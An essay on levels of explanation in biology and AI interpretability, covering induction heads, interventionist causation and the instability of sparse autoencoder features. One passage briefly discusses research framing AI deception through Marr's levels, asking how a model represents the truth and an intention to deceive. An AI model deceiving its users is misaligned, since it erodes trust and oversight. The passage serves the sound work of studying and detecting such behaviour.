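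The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) describes the layer-cake account, on which nature has a single set of levels, and explains why few people still defend it. Blood contains water and vitamins directly, with no cells in between. A blue whale and a yeast cell are both organisms, but the whale's parts include organs, while the yeast cell's include a nucleus and a membrane. Without a single set of levels, we can ask which level is most real only within one mechanism at a time.

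### Levels inside one mechanism

In *Levels* (2015), Craver suggests asking anyone who talks about levels three questions: what sorts of things are on the levels, what puts one thing above another, and what puts two things on the same level? For levels of size, the things are objects, larger objects are higher, and objects of about the same size share a level, so a puffin is roughly level with a porcupine.

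Levels of mechanism relate mechanisms to their components. X is at a lower level than Y only if X is a component of the mechanism for Y. Strictly, X and Y are activities, so a channel's opening is at a lower level than a neuron's firing. Craver gives no positive rule for when two things are at the same level and doesn't think the account needs one.

The encyclopedia's main example is memory for places. An animal finds its way through a maze partly because its hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, forms a map. The hippocampus can do this because connections between its cells grow stronger, and they grow stronger partly because of molecules called NMDA receptors. That makes four levels, each containing components of the one above. The site on a receptor where a signalling molecule binds and a transport protein in one of the small sacs that hold neurotransmitter belong to different sub-mechanisms,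 and neither is part of the other. On Craver's definition, there is therefore no answer to whether they are on the same level.

Levels of mechanism are therefore local. A brain and a glacier have separate hierarchies, and *Levels of Organization* points out that comparing them makes little sense. Being at a lower level doesn't make something more real, since "lower" only means "a working part of". Some mechanists, including Craver in later work with colleagues, now defend an even less hierarchical view, in which a mechanism is one large network of interacting parts and "levels" only refers to groups of them.

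### Marr's three questions

Neuroscientists often mean something else by levels. David Marr distinguished what a system computes and why, the steps and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends this scheme to people who study AI models and illustrates it with a cash register. At the first level, the register adds up prices. At the second, it might work in decimal, starting from the rightmost digits and carrying when a sum reaches ten, or it might use binary. At the third, either procedure could run on gears or on silicon.

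Marr's levels are "levels of analysis, not levels of organization", as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) put it. All three answers describe the same machine, and the carrying rule isn't a component of the register the way a gear is. We could ask the same three questions about one of the machine's parts, such as a logic gate in an electronic register, which also computes something, by some method, in some material. *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels*, a post on a philosophy blog, objects to the common picture of two levels, one for algorithms and one for hardware, arguing that brains and computers both have a great many levels of mechanism.

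The scheme is still useful for finding questions nobody has asked. He and colleagues apply it to deception by AI systems. A researcher could ask what would count as lying for a model and when it lies, how the model represents the truth and combines that with an intention to deceive, or which heads and layers carry out these steps. They think interpretability researchers have mostly worked on the implementation and neglected the question of what the system computes. This can waste a lot of effort, because a researcher who has misdescribed the task will look for the wrong algorithm.

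### Copying a name, from top to bottom

Suppose a language model reads "Ines Kowal opened the door to Ines" and must predict the next word. A good model will give "Kowal" a high probability, even if it never saw the name in training. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability in small Transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. They called the heads responsible for it "induction heads". The example below treats each word as one token.

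The top level is the behaviour, which here is that when a word occurs again, the model predicts whatever followed it last time. Describing the behaviour shows what needs explaining and how far the ability extends. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so memorised phrases can't be the explanation. But a description of the behaviour doesn't explain how the model does it.

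An algorithm answers that question, which is Marr's second. One possible algorithm records, at every position, the word that came just before. It then finds a position where the recorded word matches the current word, and predicts the word at that position. The word recorded at "Kowal" is "Ines", so when the current word is "Ines", the algorithm predicts "Kowal". A different algorithm would find the earlier "Ines", work out its position in the text, and move one step forward. Both give the same prediction here, so this behaviour alone can't show which one the model uses. The algorithm also doesn't specify what carries it out, and a person with a pencil could follow it just as well.

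In these models, two heads carry it out, and they are one level below the behaviour in Craver's sense. A head in the first layer writes information about each word into the residual stream at the next position. The induction head, in the second layer, uses this information to find "Kowal" and copy it. We now know which parts to disable to stop the copying. But this description is less general than the algorithm, since another model might use different heads, and it still doesn't explain how a head "finds" or "copies" anything.

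To explain that, we have to go down another level, to the two operations inside a head. If $x_i$ is the vector in the residual stream at position $i$, then (leaving out a scaling constant)

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ gives position $j$ a relevance score $s_{ij}$, and the middle formula turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

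A made-up example shows how the two heads depend on each other. Suppose $W_{QK}$ gives a score of 4 to a position whose note matches the current word and 0 to every other position. The sentence has seven positions and only "Kowal" has a matching note, so it receives $e^4/(e^4+6)$ of the attention, or 90%. Suppose also that full attention to a word adds 5 to that word's score in the model's final prediction. The prediction score for "Kowal" then rises by 4.5, which multiplies its probability relative to a word that isn't in the sentence by $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

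If we disable the first head, no position has a note, so the second head attends equally to all seven. "Kowal" then becomes only about twice as likely relative to the absent word, while "Ines" becomes about four times as likely because it occurs twice. The second head now favours the wrong name, even though it is undamaged.

The matrices explain how the model finds and copies a word, but they don't show the larger task. The same $W_{OV}$ would copy a word from any position that received attention, and nothing in it is specific to repeated patterns.

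The individual weights are the lowest level. $W_{QK}$ is the product of two smaller matrices, $W_Q^\top W_K$, and $W_{OV}$ is also a product of two. In GPT-2 small, each of a head's four small matrices has 768 × 64 entries, so two heads have about 393,000 weights. With these and the rest of the model's weights, we could calculate its output for any input, but we would not know which weights mattered to the copying or why.

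Single weights don't even have settled jobs. If $R$ is a rotation, then

$$(RW_Q)^\top(RW_K) = W_Q^\top R^\top R\,W_K = W_Q^\top W_K$$

We could therefore change every number in both matrices without changing the scores that the head gives to any position.

The same heads can also be at different levels in different hierarchies. The 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' account of "Mary and John" include induction heads and heads that attend to the previous word, which help the model detect that "John" has occurred before. A pair of heads that forms the whole mechanism for copying is thus one part of a larger mechanism for choosing a name, so each head is one level below the copying and two levels below the choice of name.

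### Layers are stages

The two heads in the small models are in different layers, but neither is at a higher level than the other, because neither is part of the other. Layers are easy to mistake for levels because people often call later layers "higher" and diagrams usually draw them at the top. The first layer's output helps cause what happens in the second, whereas the induction head is part of the copying, and Craver thinks it is awkward to call a component a cause of the whole it belongs to.

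Layer boundaries do restrict what a network can compute. All the heads in a layer read the stream at the same time, so none can use what the others in that layer write. A model with only one layer of heads therefore couldn't have the two-head mechanism above. If we swapped the two layers, the induction head would run before the other head had written the output it needs. Swapping two layers would change nothing, though, if neither used what the other wrote.

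Hendrycks and Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), report that removing entire layers often leaves a model's overall behaviour largely unchanged. They infer that the organisation of the components matters far more than any component in isolation.

The residual stream makes the result less surprising. Removing a layer deletes its terms from the running sum and changes what later layers receive, but everything earlier layers wrote is still there. Other parts of the network may also compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

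The result is a good reason not to treat a layer as a part with a single job, but a much weaker reason to ignore the parts inside a layer, because "overall behaviour" is a coarse measure. A model could lose its ability to copy unfamiliar names and still write fluent English. The commentary gives no figures for how much behaviour survives or on which tasks.

### Do causal facts choose the level?

We can intervene at every level of the copying example by changing the prompt, disabling a head, editing a matrix or altering one weight, and any of these may change the prediction. If a cause is something that one could manipulate to change its effect, there are causes at all these levels. Someone who thinks one level is privileged might still hope that the causal facts make one explanation better than the rest.

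The philosopher James Woodward, who developed the interventionist account, has argued that higher-level explanations are sometimes better than lower-level ones. His main standard is proportionality, which requires a cause to be described in just enough detail to account for its effect. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at anything red, and it pecks at a scarlet card. "Because the card was red" seems a better explanation than "because the card was scarlet", since any other shade of red would have had the same effect.

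Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionism can't support this preference. Under interventionism, anything with at least two possible values can be a causal variable, so we can construct one whose values are "scarlet" and "cyan". Since the pigeon pecks at scarlet and doesn't peck at cyan, these values match the two outcomes as exactly as "red" and "not red" do, and proportionality gives no reason to prefer either variable.

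An interventionist could add that a good explanation should cover all the ways in which the effect might come about. "Red" would then explain the pigeon's pecking better than "scarlet". But the pigeon would also have pecked if someone had fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. By this rule, the best explanation would be that the card was red or one of these other things happened, even though that is a worse explanation than "red". Similarly, an ecologist who knew that foxes had eaten the rabbits would have to cite foxes or a flood or hunters or influenza or an earthquake.

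Franklin-Hall also considers a preference for causes that work under a wide range of background conditions. This counts against the long list, since each item needs its own conditions. A red card, for example, doesn't work in the dark, though food may. But if we write the conditions into the list ("a red card in good light, or food and enough air to carry the smell, or..."), it satisfies every standard at once. The equivalent for a language model would be saying that it predicted "Kowal" because it was in one of the states that lead it to predict "Kowal".

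Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, gives the best reply. For an interventionist, we explain an event to identify changes that would have made it turn out differently. The red explanation contains everything in the scarlet one, because turning the card cyan is one way of making it not red. It also covers other colours. The long list leaves out the fact that changing the card alone would have been enough on this occasion, because making the whole list false also requires ensuring that nobody feeds or tickles the bird. An interventionist can therefore prefer the red explanation to the scarlet one without having to prefer the long list to the red explanation.

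That seems right about the pigeon, but it helps less with neural networks, because Blanchard's argument is about single events and interpretability researchers often want to explain a general ability. If the question is why pigeons peck in general, he thinks a list of all the ways may be a perfectly good answer.

The choices also differ in kind, because "red" and "scarlet" describe one cause more or less finely, whereas the matrices are components of the head. Franklin-Hall sets aside comparisons between a whole and its components because she thinks the smaller parts are plainly preferable under interventionism, since they support more predictions, as the atom-by-atom description of a neuron did.

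Interventionists can resist this pull towards the lowest level by holding the higher-level facts fixed and checking whether the remaining lower-level differences still matter. In the copying example, once we fix $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$, no further difference in the weights behind them can affect the head's output, as the rotation shows, though it could affect how the head would change with more training. This is a causal fact about the network, and it gives us a reason to describe the head by its two matrices that doesn't depend on our tastes.

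Moving from the matrices up to "a head that finds and copies" is different, because that description fits both a head that gives the matching position 90% of its attention and one that gives it 60%. With the numbers above, the first head makes "Kowal" 90 times more likely relative to an absent word, and the second only 20 times. This difference may not matter if we want to explain why "Kowal" is the model's top choice, but it does if we want to explain the exact probability. We can use causal facts to work out which details make no difference, but only once we have decided what to explain and how precisely.

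Franklin-Hall mentions two other ways to limit the choice of variables. One is to admit only "natural" properties, but she suspects that philosophers would copy the list of natural properties from science. The other, which she credits to John Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can currently control. She objects that the right level of explanation would then depend on the tools available at the time. For neural networks, this proposal would hardly narrow the choice, because anyone with a copy of the weights can alter any number in the model.

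### The charge of reductionism

Some critics think interpretability researchers have already settled on a level that is too low. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the approach reductionist. They argue that meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons. AI models are complex systems too, they argue, so researchers should start from larger patterns. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them, for instance to make a model more honest.

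They also argue that, because the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, it seems unlikely that anyone could explain its behaviour in a paragraph. A short explanation would leave out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies. They add that the results have been poor. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

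Williams and colleagues reply in a footnote that interpretability researchers can safely dismiss the charge, since looking for mechanisms doesn't commit anyone to the smallest parts. This is a good answer to the charge as stated, because someone who explains copying by two attention heads is ignoring hundreds of thousands of separate weights, much as a meteorologist ignores molecules. A pattern across many neurons could also be a component of a mechanism, so representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability can study some of the same things.

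The argument from size is also weaker than it appears, because a paragraph about two heads explains one ability and doesn't have to summarise the whole model. It does count against hopes for a short account of everything a model does.

The practical complaint is harder to answer, and Williams and colleagues' reply doesn't address it. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss induction heads, which are a success. But Elhage and colleagues worked out how these heads function in tiny models, and GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found them again, is also tiny by current standards.

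Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because temperature and pressure capture nearly everything about them that matters to a forecast. The comparison with weather assumes that large patterns of activation summarize the smaller parts of a language model just as well. Researchers would have to show this by experiment, because a pattern can be large without being a good summary.

### Nests instead of levels

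Potochnik, in *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, doubts that nature has levels in any general sense. Potochnik gives counterexamples to the common expectation that larger things contain smaller ones, change more slowly and call for more abstract descriptions. An elephant and a speck of waste are both parts of one ecosystem, although they differ enormously in size. The solder in an old water pipe gives way very slowly, but the whole water system can then fail in a moment. Abstractness belongs to our descriptions, and we can describe a molecule or an economy in as much or as little detail as we like.

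Potochnik thinks a useful concept of levels should at least let us compare one system with another, and finds that none of the usual candidates does. A mechanism's parts have parts of their own, but we have no rule for matching the levels in one mechanism to those in another.

Craver would agree with much of this, since he holds that levels of mechanism are local. The remaining dispute is partly about whether to keep the word "level". At a 2022 conference, *Defending Levels* called for "principled pluralism", which would keep the word's various uses but distinguish them carefully. *What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022) explored dropping the word except in a few narrow uses. In *Looking for Levels*, Miller (2024) sorts the criticisms by strength and thinks the mildest would require giving up only some of the wilder claims about levels.

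The word "level" can mean several things in research on neural networks. A "high-level feature" might be in a late layer, have many components, or represent something abstract. A direction that represents grief is high-level in the last sense, but it may be no larger a part of the network than a direction that represents a comma.

Wimsatt suggested how some levels could be real features of nature and not just ways of describing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought of levels as places where nature is unusually regular and predictable. If we plotted predictability against size, we would see peaks, perhaps one for molecules, with less orderly regions between them. Critics ask which regularities we should count and how. Wimsatt also thought that brains and minds are mostly "thickets", too tangled to have clear levels. A neural network might have such peaks, for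 example if whole attention heads behaved more predictably than half-heads or pairs of heads. But we would have to find the peaks by experiment, and there could be several.

Potochnik's doubts extend beyond the word "level." In her view, outside influences shape what happens inside a component more often than we expect, and components vary a great deal in what they do. That would be a problem even for nests of parts within wholes, because a part whose role keeps changing is hard to place in one.

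*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* makes a related objection to Craver, who holds that a part's function depends partly on the observer's perspective. The paper argues that the hierarchy must then depend on perspective too, since we place parts in it by their functions. The induction heads in GPT-2 small show how this could happen. Their function is to complete a pattern when we study copying and to flag a repeated name when we study the "Mary and John" sentences, so their place in the hierarchy also changes. As with blood flow in the brain, experiments can still show whether the heads contribute to the behaviour we have picked.

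## Do learned features supply a unique list of parts?

Neurons, heads and layers are part of the Transformer's design, but they turned out to be poor units of analysis, so researchers began training a second network to find better ones. This small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns to express the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary's entries are called latents. Many researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would list the first network's true features.

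### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of an SAE, the encoder, receives an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for each latent:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

Training sets $w_i$, $b$ and $c_i$. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a latent stays off unless $x$ points far enough in its direction. The second half, the decoder, has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each latent and adds these directions up in proportion to their strengths:

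$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second penalizes latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a dictionary usually has many more latents than $x$ has numbers, so the same $x$ can be written as a sum in endless ways.

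Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents to a one-layer Transformer with 512 neurons. They found the latents easier to interpret than neurons such as one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", although finding similar features in different models made them lean towards the first view.

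Before training an SAE, the experimenter has to choose a site in the network, the number of latents, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and a random seed, which determines the SAE's starting weights. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each input, so the experimenter chooses $k$ instead of $\lambda$. If the latents are canonical units, all sensible choices should give roughly the same list.

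The loss also doesn't measure how the network later uses its activations. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because they could use a latent's effect on the output as an independent check.

### What changes when the dictionary grows

The features found depend on the number of latents in the dictionary. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues reported that one latent in a small dictionary could correspond to several more specific latents in a larger one, a pattern they called feature splitting. For example, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded plain text.

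Splitting alone is compatible with the existence of natural parts, since the three latents fit inside the one as cells fit inside an organ. But larger dictionaries might also contain latents that have no counterpart in the smaller ones, or that cut across the smaller dictionaries' latents. Leask and colleagues devised a method called stitching to check for this. They trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, doubling in size from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two public dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

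To stitch, they added a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they called it a novel latent. If the error rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now included it twice, and they called the added latent a reconstruction latent. They used each reconstruction latent to replace the latents it duplicated, instead of adding it alongside them.

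Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. In GPT-2 small, latents whose best match in the smaller dictionary had a similarity below 0.7 tended to be novel. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

The dictionary with 1,536 latents has one for the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the 768-latent dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all the novel latents from the larger dictionary to the smaller one cut its error by almost 10%. The smaller dictionary is therefore incomplete, and its errors don't come only from describing things too coarsely. Leask and colleagues found novel latents each time they stitched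 a dictionary to one twice its size, up to 12,288 latents.

More surprisingly, some of the reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger dictionary had combined parts instead of splitting them.

### Blue squares

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would combine parts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the network uses six perpendicular directions of length 1, and represents a blue square as the sum of the blue and square directions. One dictionary has six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while another has nine, one for each combination.

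| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a blue square | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | "blue square" at √2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Sparsity charge | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The strength is √2 because two directions of length 1 at right angles add up to a vector of length √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the second has a 29% lower sparsity penalty. Its three extra latents don't add to the loss, which has no term for the size of the dictionary. Training will therefore tend towards the compounds whenever the dictionary has room for them.

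This doesn't make the nine latents a better account of the network. If later layers use colour without regard to shape, the network uses "blue", and the second dictionary has no latent for it. If no blue square had appeared in training, the six latents could still describe one, but the second dictionary would have learned only the other eight combinations and would have no latent that fits. If a later layer instead responded only to blue squares, the compound might be the better unit, even though the loss would be unchanged.

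Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are compounds by training a meta-SAE, a second SAE that reconstructs the decoder directions of the first. They applied one with 2,304 meta-latents to the GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, and it used about four meta-latents to reconstruct each latent's direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

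They also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to identify the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents in an ordinary dictionary of about the same size, so "Einstein" seems to combine latents from the smaller dictionary, much as "blue square" combines "blue" and "square".

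This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries can be divided, but the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the directions it reconstructs, and the other 45% might include whatever is specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE also only divides directions, without testing whether the network ever uses the pieces separately.

Changing the dictionary size can't easily solve both problems, since small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain compounds. Latents in larger dictionaries also tend to respond less reliably to new examples. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested this by asking a language model to write new passages similar to those that activate a latent. If a latent responds to watermelons, it should respond to new sentences about watermelons. On average, the share of new passages that activated the latents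 fell as dictionaries grew, in seven types of SAE. In a dictionary with a million latents, they examined 1,347 whose meaning seemed very clear, and 82 of these responded to half or fewer of the new passages.

The sparsity penalty can cause this too. If a dictionary has latents for both mathematics and algebra, activating both on a passage about algebra adds a larger penalty than activating one. Training may therefore make the "mathematics" latent inactive on algebra passages, so that it represents only mathematics other than algebra.

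### Training the same dictionary twice

Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the experimenter's purpose, which is the kind of choice explanatory pluralists expect. But no purpose gives an experimenter reason to prefer one random seed to another.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The dictionaries saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

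Some of the other latents were interpretable. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still appeared in none of the others.

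Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94% of latents having a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Paulo and Belrose attribute such differences partly to dictionary size and partly to the type of SAE. Larger dictionaries agree less, and older SAEs that penalize activity agree more than TopK ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 small and compared them with other types of dictionary. They called a latent stable if a similar decoder direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

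| Type of SAE | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge on activity | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

More training helped only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

The runs agree most about the latents that most affect the model's output. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tend to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words.

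Taken together, the unstable latents from one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another. Two dictionaries could describe the same plane using different axes, just as a position on a map can be given by distances north and east or by distances north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers don't claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

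Higher agreement between training runs isn't always evidence of better units. The archetypal SAE, one proposed cure for instability, builds its directions from the data. *Aligned Training* (2026), which reports higher agreement from a different training method, attributes the archetypal SAE's gains to the shared initial values of the runs being compared. Dictionaries that start from the same values may well end up similar whether or not the network contains real units for them to find.

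Even with a fixed dictionary, an input can have more than one description. Suppose we merge the two dictionaries for coloured shapes into one with fifteen latents and allow up to two to be active at a time. One encoder can represent a blue square as "blue" plus "square" and another as "blue square", and both will reconstruct it perfectly. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

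But they also proved that repeated training should give nearly the same latents and strengths if the reconstruction is good, there is plenty of data, latents that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and latents occur in enough different combinations. A modified SAE based on this work was more stable than the standard TopK SAE and reconstructed activations better.

Nelson and colleagues point out that consistency between runs is a prerequisite for finding the true features. It can't be sufficient, because some errors would recur in every run. Whatever the seed, the sparsity penalty for a blue square is lower with one "blue square" latent than with separate latents for "blue" and "square". Every run could therefore learn the same nine compounds even if the network only ever used colours and shapes separately.

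### Would random directions do as well?

Researchers can directly measure how many features an SAE recovers if they create the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. But one type, TopK, recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

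When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the similar method BatchTopK recovered only three of 3,200 with reasonable accuracy. Both gave fairly good reconstructions, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right parts.

Nobody knows the right answer for a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones they had partly prevented from learning. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, the encoder directions were fixed, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

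| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a review, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can switch the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language Parisians speak stays French. Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random starting values.

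If a dictionary of nearly random directions can pass these tests, passing them doesn't show that the latents are the network's own features. But the paper's summary, that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, slightly overstates the result, because it takes the best baseline on each test and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across several models, layers and SAE types, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

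The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions still have a lot of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers that maximum to 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68, so this room for learning can't fully explain the baseline's success.

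Comparing seeds might expose such dictionaries. If two latents started from unrelated directions and both moved as far towards the same feature as the 0.8 limit allowed, their similarity to each other would be only 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that comparing seeds does expose SAEs trained on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The latents could still get high interpretability scores, but few reappeared with another seed.

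Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". A dictionary can also be useful without being canonical, and its performance on practical tasks is a separate question.

### What would a good list look like?

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argued that researchers had been collecting tests without saying what a dictionary is for. They propose that its latents should be "atomic interpretable units", a set of coordinates in which people can state explanations. From this aim they derive five requirements:

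- each latent represents one concept;
- no two latents represent the same concept;
- the dictionary covers all the concepts;
- no latent goes unused;
- only a few latents are active on any one input.

They then evaluated more than 600 SAEs, focusing on the dominant latents, which account for the largest share of total activation. To test whether a latent represents one concept, they had a language model write a description of it. A language model then used the description to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The dominant latents were also more redundant, with 1.64 times the average number of near-duplicates in the median dictionary.

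The first difference is small. It appeared in 65% of the dictionaries and wasn't significant for two of the seven types of SAE. Most of the models were also small, and the score depends on a language model's judgement. Still, the opposite result would be preferable, because an explanation that uses a dictionary relies most on the dominant latents.

Parts can be hard to count because latents that respond to different inputs can have similar effects on the output. In a dictionary for Pythia 160M, one latent responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text they were active 316 and 57 times, but together only seven times, so anyone who looked at the inputs would count two parts. However, their decoder directions are similar, and when Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations, the effects on its predictions were almost the same, so someone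 who looked only at the outputs might count one part.

Their first requirement also applies only to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity", so somebody has to decide whether "dog" is one concept or each breed needs its own. They justify the last requirement on the grounds that nobody could take in an explanation with a thousand terms. A dictionary that met all five requirements would be an excellent list for a particular audience at a particular level of detail, but the canonical units were meant to be more than that.

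### No such units, or the wrong tool?

These results count strongly against the claim that the latents of current SAEs are canonical units. The list of latents changes with the dictionary's size and often with the random seed, small dictionaries miss some features, and many latents in large ones can be divided.

A network could still have canonical units. Korznikov and colleagues built 3,200 features into their artificial data, and most of the SAEs missed nearly all of them. The coloured shapes show how this could happen in a trained network, because the SAE's loss rewards compact descriptions even when the network uses simpler parts. But *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that sparse coding can recover individual features from polysemantic activations if the features are sparse and never negative and the network has enough capacity to represent them. Recovery generally fails when capacity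 is too small.

Such proofs and simulations assume that activations are sums of separate features, each with its own direction. If a real network isn't like that, there may be no true list of directions for an SAE to find. Leask and colleagues mention a group of GPT-2 latents that represent the days of the week as a circle. A circle has no natural axes, so the sensible unit might be the plane that contains it, and the individual latents might be only an arbitrary way to describe positions in that plane. This would fit the finding that unstable latents occupy the same region from one run to the next. A unique list might still exist, but it would include planes and larger spaces as well as single directions.

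Leask and colleagues leave the question open. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and their methods don't identify canonical units or determine which dictionary size to use. They suggest either looking for such units with a different approach or trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Other researchers have begun to decompose the weights instead of the activations. Paulo and Belrose go further towards pluralism and recommend treating the latents as a useful way to divide up activation space, rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

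That advice works well for differences in dictionary size but less well for differences in seed. Two dictionaries trained for the same purpose from different seeds can reconstruct the same activations equally well with largely different latents. If each dictionary is only a set of coordinates, they don't conflict, any more than two maps with different grid lines do. But if a researcher says that the model detected a Supreme Court citation and used it to choose the next word, she is making a claim about the model, and its truth shouldn't depend on which seed she used. To support it, she needs evidence about what later parts of the network do with the activation, which the SAE's loss doesn't measure.

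## Does a behaviour have a single circuit behind it?

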